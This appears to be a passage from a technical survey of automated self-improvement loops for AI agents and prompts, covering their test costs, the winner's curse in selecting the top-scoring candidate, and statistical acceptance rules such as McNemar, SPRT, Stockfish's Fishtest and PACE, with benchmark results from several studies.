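| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

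All nine harnesses improved on both groups of tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because accepting only edits that don't lower either group's score biases the loop toward that result. The smallest improvement in the group hidden from the proposer, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, was one extra pass in 66 attempts. The larger gains, such as those on AppWorld, are far too big to be luck.

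How much a loop gains also depends on the harness it starts from. Zhang and colleagues and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started with a deliberately bare harness, which leaves many easy improvements to find. When Meta-Harness started from a strong hand-built harness on Terminal-Bench, it gained 1.7 points.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same scheme to programs instead of agents by editing an algorithm's code. According to Lee and colleagues, its proposer receives a selection of earlier programs with their scores, about 22,000 tokens per step. It suits problems where a computer can score the result exactly, for instance by counting how many multiplications an algorithm needs. Exact scoring removes the risk, present in all the agent loops, that a higher score is due to luck. If one program needs 48 multiplications and another needs 49, a second run will give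 the same result, although the score may still measure the wrong thing.

### Why testing dominates the cost

To test an agent, the loop has to run it through whole tasks, each with many calls to a model. The cost grows with the number of candidates multiplied by the number of tasks and attempts. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of such a search at more than $22,000.

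In the breakdown for Polyglot, writing a new version of the agent costs about $0.12, and testing it on 50 tasks costs $6.00, 50 times as much. Using fewer tasks saves money but makes the score less reliable. If an agent's true pass rate is 35 percent, its score on 50 tasks will typically be off by 6 or 7 percentage points. Halving that error takes 200 tasks, which costs four times as much.

### Judging and predicting edits before testing them

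Fu and colleagues built SIFT to identify which candidates are worth testing. It starts from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent and edits the same kind of code. Its proposer is given the code and the results of earlier runs. After each edit, a judge model compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents and predicts which agent in each pair is better. The judge is not given any benchmark tasks or results. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44.

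The judge can contradict itself, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. SIFT handles this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. Each agent i has a strength θ, and the chance that it beats agent j is

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the results so far. It then chooses parents by combining this ranking with their measured accuracy, with a penalty for agents it has already used often. SIFT still tests agents, starting with the most promising, first on 4 tasks to catch broken ones and then on 50. The loop can build on an agent that is still waiting for its test.

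The best agent goes on to a final test on all 225 Polyglot tasks. With the model o3-mini, SIFT's score rose from 14.2 to 35.1 percent in 30 steps for about $150, and three repeats ended between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7 percent in 80 steps, but SIFT used a newer model to write its edits because the original was no longer available, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. With matching models, SIFT scored 31.1 percent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5, a difference of about one task, and SIFT used roughly two-thirds of the processor time.

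*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) replaces the judge with a simple formula. The formula combines eight numbers computed from an edit's text with the parent's pass rate to predict how well the edited agent will do. At each step the proposer writes eight edits, and the loop tests only the one predicted to do best. The version with the most passes on the selection set is chosen, and its reported score comes from a held-out set.

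The formula learns from examples, and collecting them takes most of the test budget. Each run first tests 96 edits four times on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 6,144 tests. This is 66 percent of the budget on Polyglot and 72 percent on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. The comparison loop, which selects parents in the Huxley-Gödel way, had the same total budget and could use nearly all of it for searching. The table gives average held-out scores over twelve runs, in percent.

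| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Best of the 96 edits | Huxley-Gödel selection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Prediction leads in all four rows, but not by much. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, its lead over Huxley-Gödel selection is 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it could be zero. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Darzi and colleagues still compared the methods on equal terms, with repeated runs and fresh tasks, which few studies in this area do.

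*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses predictions earlier, to guide how the edit is written. It scores new agents on ten preliminary tasks. In the median run, the average pass rate rose from 17.0 percent with the existing method, HyperAgents, to 29.5 percent with guidance. The share of agents that passed at least four of the ten tasks, the threshold for a full test, rose from 5 to 45 percent, so this kind of loop wastes fewer tests on weak candidates.

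### ELITE and the value of the test signal

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that also edits an agent's source code but runs no task tests in the loop. The proposer receives that code and a short history of earlier changes, but no task results. It looks for weaknesses in the code and suggests several improvements, and the system applies each one separately to the same parent agent.

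Because ELITE has no scores for picking a winner, a model reads the finished versions and works out which of the new mechanisms fit together, which overlap or conflict, and which are incomplete or needlessly complex. It then writes one new agent that contains a compatible set. Automatic checks confirm that the code compiles, that its tools respond and that the main program runs. If the new agent fails these checks, the loop keeps the parent. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks. After a fixed number of generations, the loop returns the current agent.

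On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of software repairs, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3 percent but took 3.2 times as long. Their leads over ELITE amount to less than one task and less than two tasks, respectively. Schmidhuber and several others who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine also worked on ELITE, so they had no obvious reason to run a weak version of the older system.

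ELITE gained 25.6 points without tests, while the two loops with tests gained 26.7 and 28.3. Most of the improvement reported for such loops may therefore come from the model's knowledge of how to write a good coding agent, with the tests adding little. Similarly, picking the top scorer from the 96 edits in the table above improved the held-out score by only 1.6 to 3.2 points.

That reading needs some caution, because ELITE differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine in more than its lack of test-based selection. ELITE combines several improvements at once, which could help as much as test-based selection does. In that case the tests did contribute, and ELITE made up for their absence. All three systems may also have come close to the model's limit on these tasks, which would hide any difference between the methods. With 60 tasks, the comparison could also easily miss an advantage of several points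 for either side. On the other hand, if the two Gödel machines chose their agents on the same 60 tasks, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine did in its own main experiment, their scores include some luck from the selection and ELITE's doesn't, so the real gap could be even smaller.

The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of task. In Lee and colleagues' text classification experiment, the proposer found much weaker harnesses when it couldn't read the transcripts. In one of the datasets, the task is to identify which chemicals react to form a given molecule, with 180 possible answers. A model has probably been trained on a great deal of text about building coding agents and very little about the quirks of that dataset, so it has much more to learn from seeing its failures on the dataset.

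## Why does the winning score overstate the gain?

The true gain of a candidate is the difference between its pass rate and the incumbent's over all the tasks it might face, most of which are not in the test suite. A loop can measure the difference only on its selection set, so

measured gain = true gain + error.

The error comes partly from the choice of tasks, since a small set may happen to suit one version better, and partly from chance in the attempts. Its typical size, the standard error, is √((q − d²)/n), where q is the share of discordant tasks, d is the measured gain and n is the number of tasks. In the earlier example of 60 passes against 64, with 16 discordant tasks out of 100, the standard error is 4 points, as large as the gain.

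The error in a candidate's score averages out to zero over many possible selection sets if someone picks the candidate before seeing any results, but not if the choice depends on the results. Suppose four candidates are all as good as the incumbent, and their measured gains are −4, −1, +3 and +6 points. The loop picks the last one and logs a gain of 6 points, all of it error. When the candidates differ in quality, the one with the highest score tends to be both good and lucky. This upward bias in the winner's score is called the winner's curse.

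### The same effect in other fields

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to turn out worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

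*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so that option's error averages zero, and the chosen option's average error must be zero or more.

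The bias depends on the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high on average by 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

The bias shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the bias for three equally good options is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 when the options are spaced one standard error apart, and to 0.21 when they are spaced two apart. The original paper gave these last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in a simulation, so real differences between options reduce the bias less than it reported.

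Errors that all the candidates share do less harm, because only errors that differ between candidates can make the wrong one win. If a selection set happens to be easy, every candidate's score rises, but the same one still wins.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. In their simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. If all the scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best bet among the candidates, but it is probably not as good as its score suggests, and it may be worse than the incumbent.

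### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this theory to loops that keep whichever version scores better. Their model covers one round, in which K candidates and the incumbent run on a fresh selection set of n tasks. The measured gain of candidate number k is

Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

- Δₖ is the candidate's true gain. True gains vary from one candidate to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation s. If most proposals do harm, μ is negative.
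- c is the shared error. It is the same for every candidate in the round, because they all face the same tasks and the same incumbent.
- ηₖ is the candidate's individual error, with a standard deviation e. Its variance e² equals the individual error variance per task divided by n. The variance per task is half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results, so for two equally good candidates that disagree on 10 percent of tasks it is 0.05.

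Three more quantities follow from these:

- σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the candidates' measured gains within the round.
- h² = s² / (s² + e²) is the share of that spread, measured as variance, that reflects real differences.
- κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds the average of its round by σκ. A share h² of that lead is real and the rest is luck. The shared error averages zero on a fresh selection set, so the winner's expected overstatement is

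(1 − h²) · σ · κ.

If four candidates are equally good, s and h² are both zero, and σ equals e. With an individual error variance of 0.05 per task and 16 tasks, e is √(0.05/16), or 5.6 points, and the overstatement is 1.03 times that, about 5.8 points. With 256 tasks, sixteen times as many, the overstatement falls to a quarter of that, about 1.4 points.

The table adds a case in which the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points. All figures are averages, in percentage points.

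| Candidates | Tasks | Winner's measured lead over its round | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 16 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Equally good | 256 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| True gains vary by 4 points | 16 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| True gains vary by 4 points | 256 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

When the candidates differ, a larger selection set also improves the choice, raising the real part of the winner's lead from 2.4 to 3.9 points. But that lead is over the other candidates, not the incumbent. If the average proposal lowers the pass rate by 5 points, the winner on 16 tasks will, on average, appear to gain 2.1 points but actually lose 2.6.

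Multiplying the winner's lead by the share h² gives the best estimate of the real lead. If h² is 0.34 and the winner leads its round by 10 points, that estimate is 3.4 points. Hu and Tang tested a correction of this kind that uses only results the loop already has. With 16 tasks, the winners' average lead was 5.0 points too high before the correction and within 0.6 points of the held-out value afterwards. The correction is much less reliable for a single run, and it can't remove errors that all the candidates share.

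### Accepted changes and slow decline

The formula covers the best-scoring candidate of every round, including rounds where the loop keeps the incumbent. A progress log usually lists only the changes the loop accepted. Under greedy acceptance, these all had a measured gain above zero, so luck inflates their measured gains even more on average.

Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single candidate that lowers the pass rate by exactly one standard error, which could realistically be 8 points for 16 tasks. The error in its measured score averages zero over all possible tests, but the loop accepts the candidate only if the error is above 8 points. This happens about 16 percent of the time, and the error then averages 1.53 standard errors, or 12.2 points. The average gain in the log is therefore 4.2 points, although the change made the system 8 points worse.

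Such changes can add up over many rounds. Suppose that every candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent, and that the loop tests four candidates per round on 16 fresh tasks. If the individual and shared errors each have a variance of 0.05 per task, at least one candidate will appear to beat the incumbent in about 71 percent of rounds. After 20 rounds, the loop will have accepted about 14 changes, logged each one as a gain, and lost about 28 points. With 256 tasks per round, it would still accept a change in about 37 percent of rounds. This assumes that candidates stay 2 points worse than the current incumbent. A real decline would probably slow, because a bad incumbent is easier to improve on.

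*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports something similar in loops that edited the prompts of small Qwen models for school mathematics problems. The models sampled their answers at random, and no large improvement was available. With greedy acceptance, the loops made 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100 percent of these changes, depending on the model, brought no improvement. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below its starting accuracy. The largest lost nothing, and the middle one's average loss of 3.1 points was well within the variation between runs. With only three runs per model, the evidence that changes were pointless is much stronger than the evidence that they did lasting damage.

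### Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested their model on loops in which a Qwen model rewrites the instruction it works under. They used three sets of tasks:

- TREC asks the model to sort questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for.
- Banking77 asks it to sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

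The starting instruction is a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the same selection set every round. The results were measured on 600 held-out tasks.

In exploratory runs, every candidate was scored on held-out tasks, including the ones the loop rejected. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC at least 75 percent of first-round candidates were improvements. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of candidates beat the incumbent, depending on the model and the task. The average candidate lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and stronger proposers did little better. In most rounds, these loops were therefore choosing among mostly harmful changes, and acceptance inflates the measured gain most in that situation.

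The authors pre-registered the main study, writing down their hypotheses and planned comparisons before the first run. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each condition from different random seeds. Some conditions used greedy acceptance with 16, 64 or 256 selection tasks. Others used stricter acceptance rules, which did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The mistakes shown to the proposer came from a separate pool of tasks, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

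The table shows averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The held-out gain is the increase in held-out accuracy from the starting instruction to the final one. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. Qwen2.5 model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 tasks | Excess with 16 / 64 / 256 tasks |
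|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

With 16 selection tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points above. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four cases and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. In the Banking77 loops with 16 selection tasks, the recorded score rose by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Three exploratory runs had shown a larger loss of 5.4 points, but the eight new runs did not reproduce it. The recorded score in a greedy loop can evidently rise a lot without any real improvement in the system, but this study gives no firm evidence that the loop makes the system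 worse over a whole run.

Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K, where no condition gained more than 3.1 points. A more accurate test makes good candidates easier to identify, but only if the proposer has written some.

These loops started from a very poor instruction, which left room for large real gains, but loops in practice often start from something that already works. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that it had written in an earlier run. With 16 selection tasks, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points, so nearly all the reported progress was luck. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang treat the combined statistical tests as exploratory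 because they planned four runs per condition and added four more after seeing the results.

### When a lucky version becomes the incumbent

The formula assumes a fresh selection set in every round, but most loops reuse the same one, so the incumbent keeps whatever luck it had when it won. Suppose an incumbent's true pass rate is 60 percent but it passes 66 percent of the selection set. A candidate with a true pass rate of 63 percent and average luck will score 63 percent, and the loop will reject it even though it is better. A candidate with a true pass rate of 57 percent would need more than 9 points of luck to be accepted. The incumbent's luck therefore works like a stricter acceptance rule that keeps out bad changes and some good ones, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

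*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that the protective side of this effect holds in a simpler situation, where a team picks the top scorer from several models, trains an update of it, and tests the update against the original on the same tasks. Under the paper's assumptions, reusing the tasks does not raise the risk of a false upgrade above the level the team set. One assumption is that the updates do not depend on the test results, which is not true when a proposer reads failed attempts from the selection set.

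Lock-in also depends on how much a candidate resembles the incumbent. If an edit leaves most of an instruction unchanged, the new version may pass many of the same tasks for the same accidental reasons. Luck then raises both scores, so the new version isn't at a disadvantage.

The results of the pre-registered runs are consistent with some lock-in. With 16 tasks, changes accepted in the first round, before any tasks were reused, overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 points. The model, allowing for acceptance, gave 9.0, though its errors for single tasks were several points. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won on the same tasks, overstated the gain by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh tasks. These smaller errors still added up. After subtracting the starting instruction's own excess, the incumbent's score exceeded its held-out accuracy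 by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten.

It is less clear whether lock-in made the loops miss any real improvements. In the main exploratory runs, 16 percent of candidates from round 11 onwards beat the incumbent on held-out tasks, but only 1.7 percent beat it on the selection set. Most of those held-out gains could be noise, because they were below 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement. Only 2.3 percent of the candidates gained more than 1.8 points.

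Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new selection set of 64 TREC tasks every round, which prevents lock-in. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and its average held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in may therefore have done more good than harm in this setting. But the runs with fresh tasks also had fewer usable candidates per round, and three runs are too few to settle the question.

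### Reported and real gains in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang measured the same bias in the two prompt optimizers described earlier, both of which return the version with the best score on a selection set. The prompts were for Qwen3.5-4B, and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the new instructions. The table gives the gain on the selection set, then the real gain on 600 held-out tasks, both in percentage points and averaged over five runs. In the rows marked "strong start", GEPA began from the best program of one of its earlier runs.

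| Optimizer | Task | 16 selection tasks: reported / real | 256 selection tasks: reported / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
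| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

On TREC, the reported gain from GEPA with 16 selection tasks was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. This gap matters to a developer who takes an optimizer's selection score as the result. It does not cast doubt on the scores that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because those came from separate test tasks.

A larger selection set made GEPA's reported gains much more accurate but did not make its prompts better. GEPA has a fixed budget of test runs, and a small selection set leaves more of it for trying new prompts. In extended TREC runs, GEPA collected 91 programs with 16 selection tasks, for a real gain of 18.5 points, and 9 programs with 256 tasks, for a real gain of 19.0 points. The extra search with the small set seems to have made up for the less reliable choices. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions with either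 set, so the small set gave it no such advantage, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC.

The formula predicts how GEPA's overstatement varies with the number of tasks and candidates, but its values are too low. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. This may be because GEPA picks parents by their results on the selection set, so luck also influences which candidates exist.

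Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a smaller effect on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They tuned prompts for eleven models and compared ways of reporting the result. On the questions used to pick it, the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That reference is a nearly equally weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so part of the gap is the winner's real lead over the others. Another method in the study gives a closer comparison by repeatedly picking a winner on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest. The winning prompt's original score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above the result from that method. Even a small bias can change a decision. For example, GLM-4 scored 25.5 percent with its default prompt and 25.7 percent with the winning prompt, but only 24.5 percent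 when the winner was scored on questions that were not used to pick it.

### From instructions to agents

Hu and Tang studied only changes to instructions, on tasks with short answers and fixed scoring rules. They did not test agents or coding tasks, and their largest proposer had 27 billion parameters. Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to overstate the gain whenever scores are noisy, but the size of the bias depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ. Both may be different for a harness.

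An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which adds another source of error to each candidate's score separately. This extra error makes the winner's curse larger if the true differences between candidates stay the same. Running each task several times reduces it, but does not reduce the error that arises when the selection set happens to contain tasks that suit one harness.

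As a rough example, suppose a loop tests 60 equally good harnesses once each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and any two of them get different results on a tenth of the tasks. For 60 candidates, κ is about 2.3, so the winner's score will be about 5.5 points too high on average. That is more than three times the 1.7 points by which the best Meta-Harness version beat the hand-built harness on that benchmark. The calculation covers only one round, though, while real loops run many rounds and their harnesses are not equally good.

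## When is a better score good enough to accept a change?

In the earlier example, the incumbent passed 60 of 100 tasks and the candidate passed 64. The candidate passed ten tasks that the incumbent failed, and failed six that the incumbent passed. A paired test uses only these 16 discordant tasks.

If the two versions are equally good, each discordant task is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided McNemar test calculates how often 16 fair tosses would give ten or more heads:

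(C(16, 10) + C(16, 11) + … + C(16, 16)) / 2^16 = 14,893 / 65,536 = 0.227.

A candidate that is no better than the incumbent would therefore win ten or more of the 16 discordant tasks about 23 percent of the time. To meet the usual 5 percent standard, it would have to win at least 12. These figures assume that the loop tested only one candidate. If it tested four, each only as good as the incumbent, the chance that at least one would win ten or more of its 16 discordant tasks could be as high as 64 percent.

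### How many tasks a small gain needs

If a share q of all tasks is discordant and the candidate's true gain is d, the candidate should win a share 1/2 + d/(2q) of the discordant tasks. With 16 percent of tasks discordant and a true gain of 4 percentage points, it should win 62.5 percent of them. It takes many tasks to distinguish that rate from 50 percent. The table shows how many tasks are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain at the 5 percent significance level, if 16 percent of tasks are discordant.

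| True gain | Discordant tasks won | Discordant tasks needed | All tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 75% | 23 | about 140 |
| 4 points | 62.5% | 97 | about 600 |
| 2 points | 56.3% | 394 | about 2,500 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. A gain of a given size is easier to detect when the edit changes the result on fewer tasks. If an edit gains the same 4 points but changes the result on only 8 percent of tasks, three-quarters of those changes are improvements, and about 290 tasks are enough. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points from the instruction rewrites in their study would take a few hundred tasks.

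### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A loop that runs 600 tasks on every candidate wastes most of them when the candidate is obviously good or bad. Repeating the McNemar test after every task and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5 percent would use fewer tasks, but each extra test adds another chance of accepting a candidate by luck. If the two versions are equally good, this method accepts the candidate 8.8 percent of the time within the first 16 discordant tasks, and the rate keeps rising after that.

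A sequential test sets its limits to allow for repeated looks at the results. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that the candidate wins 50 percent of discordant tasks and that it wins 62.5 percent. A win is 1.25 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first (0.625/0.5), and a loss is 0.75 times as likely (0.375/0.5). The test adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios, +0.223 for each win and −0.288 for each loss. For error rates of 5 percent, the loop accepts the candidate when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and rejects it at −2.94. Between those limits, it runs another task.

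Ten wins and six losses give a total of only 0.51, so the loop would have to keep testing. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the SPRT needs about 85 discordant tasks on average, compared with about 168 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates.

### Fishtest, the test system for the Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers have used sequential tests for years on a public system called Fishtest. A developer submits a change, and volunteers' computers play the changed engine against the current one until an SPRT reaches a limit. Fishtest plays each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours, and scores the two games as a pair with five possible results, from two losses to two wins. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, scoring pairs needs much less testing than scoring single games. It works for much the same reason as pairing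 tasks, since an opening that favours White helps each engine once.

The two hypotheses are differences in Elo, a scale of chess strength. On the ordinary scale, a lead of 2 Elo means scoring about 50.3 percent. Fishtest uses a normalized version that adjusts for how much results vary, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games are drawn. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the two differences as 0 and 2 Elo for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones.

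A change must first pass a test in short games, where each player gets 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and then a second test in games six times as long. With a 5 percent error rate in each test, a change that adds nothing passes the first test one time in 20 and both tests at most one time in 400.

A developer who simplifies the code only has to show that the engine is not noticeably weaker, so the test uses different bounds, −1.75 and 0.25. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1312* (2025) lists one such change, a simpler way of detecting stalemate. It passed after 191,520 short games (49,633 wins and 49,582 losses) and 212,934 long ones. An acceptance rule for agents could make the same distinction. A new instruction or tool adds complexity even when it does no harm, while an edit that shortens the harness is worth having at an equal score.

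These totals show how much computing it takes to detect small differences. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* puts a short game at about half a minute on one processor core and a long one at about three minutes. At those rates, testing the stalemate change took the equivalent of about 510 days on one core. Fishtest can manage this because it can draw on tens of thousands of cores, according to the Stockfish team. It can also keep playing new games, whereas an agent loop soon runs out of tasks.

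Stockfish has several rules to keep developers from skewing test results. *Creating my first test* asks developers to test one idea at a time and not to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug early on. Reviewers can still reject a change that passes. The FAQ limits each idea to four or five tries, because more tries make it more likely that a version passes by luck. With five versions that add nothing, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one passes the short games.

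Fishtest is subject to the winner's curse. Its FAQ says that the estimated gains of accepted changes are biased upward, and that their sum is usually larger than the gain measured in a later match against an older release. A good acceptance test limits how many bad changes get in, but it doesn't remove this bias.

### PACE: accepting a change by betting on it

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, applies sequential testing to loops that edit agents. It treats each comparison as a series of bets on the candidate:

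1. The test starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same task. If both pass or both fail, nothing changes.
3. If only the candidate passes, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5. If only the incumbent passes, it is multiplied by 0.5.
4. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

Eight straight wins are enough to accept a change, since they bring the wealth to 1.5^8, or 25.6. Eleven wins and two losses are also enough, bringing it to 21.6. Ten wins and six losses leave 0.90, less than the starting wealth, so PACE would reject the 64-pass candidate unless nearly all its wins came first.

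The limit of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many tasks the loop runs and whenever it stops. For a stricter 1 percent limit, the wealth has to reach 100.

This guarantee covers one candidate. A loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five of them on average. The guarantee also assumes that the loop didn't pick the candidate for its results on the same tasks. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing tasks from earlier rounds, breaks the guarantee. ZayxShawn's loops test one edit per round but reuse the tasks, so only experiments support their low error rate over a whole run.

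PACE has limited power to detect small gains. Its multipliers are the likelihood ratios of an SPRT whose second hypothesis is that the candidate wins 75 percent of discordant tasks, so a candidate's wealth grows in the long run only if it wins more than about 63 percent of them. A candidate with a true gain of 4 points and 16 percent discordant tasks wins 62.5 percent of them, so its wealth tends to shrink slowly and reaches 20 only through a lucky streak. The chance of this is about 12 percent within 16 discordant tasks and about 50 percent within 97. With 97, the fixed-size test in the table above detects the gain 80 percent of the time. Over a long test, PACE would detect such a gain more often with a smaller bet, such as a quarter of the wealth each time, which gives the same multipliers as the SPRT example above, 1.25 and 0.75.

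### What PACE did in experiments

ZayxShawn's mathematics loops from the previous section used 40 problems to select changes and 120 separate ones to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so exactly one large improvement was available. The table gives averages over five runs. A false change is an accepted change that did not improve results on the 120 problems. The gain is in percentage points, with the standard deviation between runs.

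| Model | Rule | Changes per run | False changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

In every run, PACE accepted the real improvement and nothing else, and it used about 18 percent fewer test attempts than greedy acceptance. The greedy loops also accepted changes that did nothing or did harm, but with the 1.5B model they ended at the same accuracy as PACE. With the 3B model, the average difference of 20 points is within the variation between runs, so PACE's clearer advantage there is consistency.

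An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also accepted only the real improvement. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from requiring evidence before accepting a change, and testing sequentially mainly reduced the number of test attempts. A gain of 57 points is very easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18, though 17 percent of the changes it accepted were false.

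In the experiment described earlier, where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run. PACE and the other statistical rules averaged less than one, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started.

### Stricter rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study gives a less favourable result. It compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules on the instruction-rewriting loops from the previous section:

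- The McNemar rule accepts the best candidate only if it beats the incumbent at the 5 percent level.
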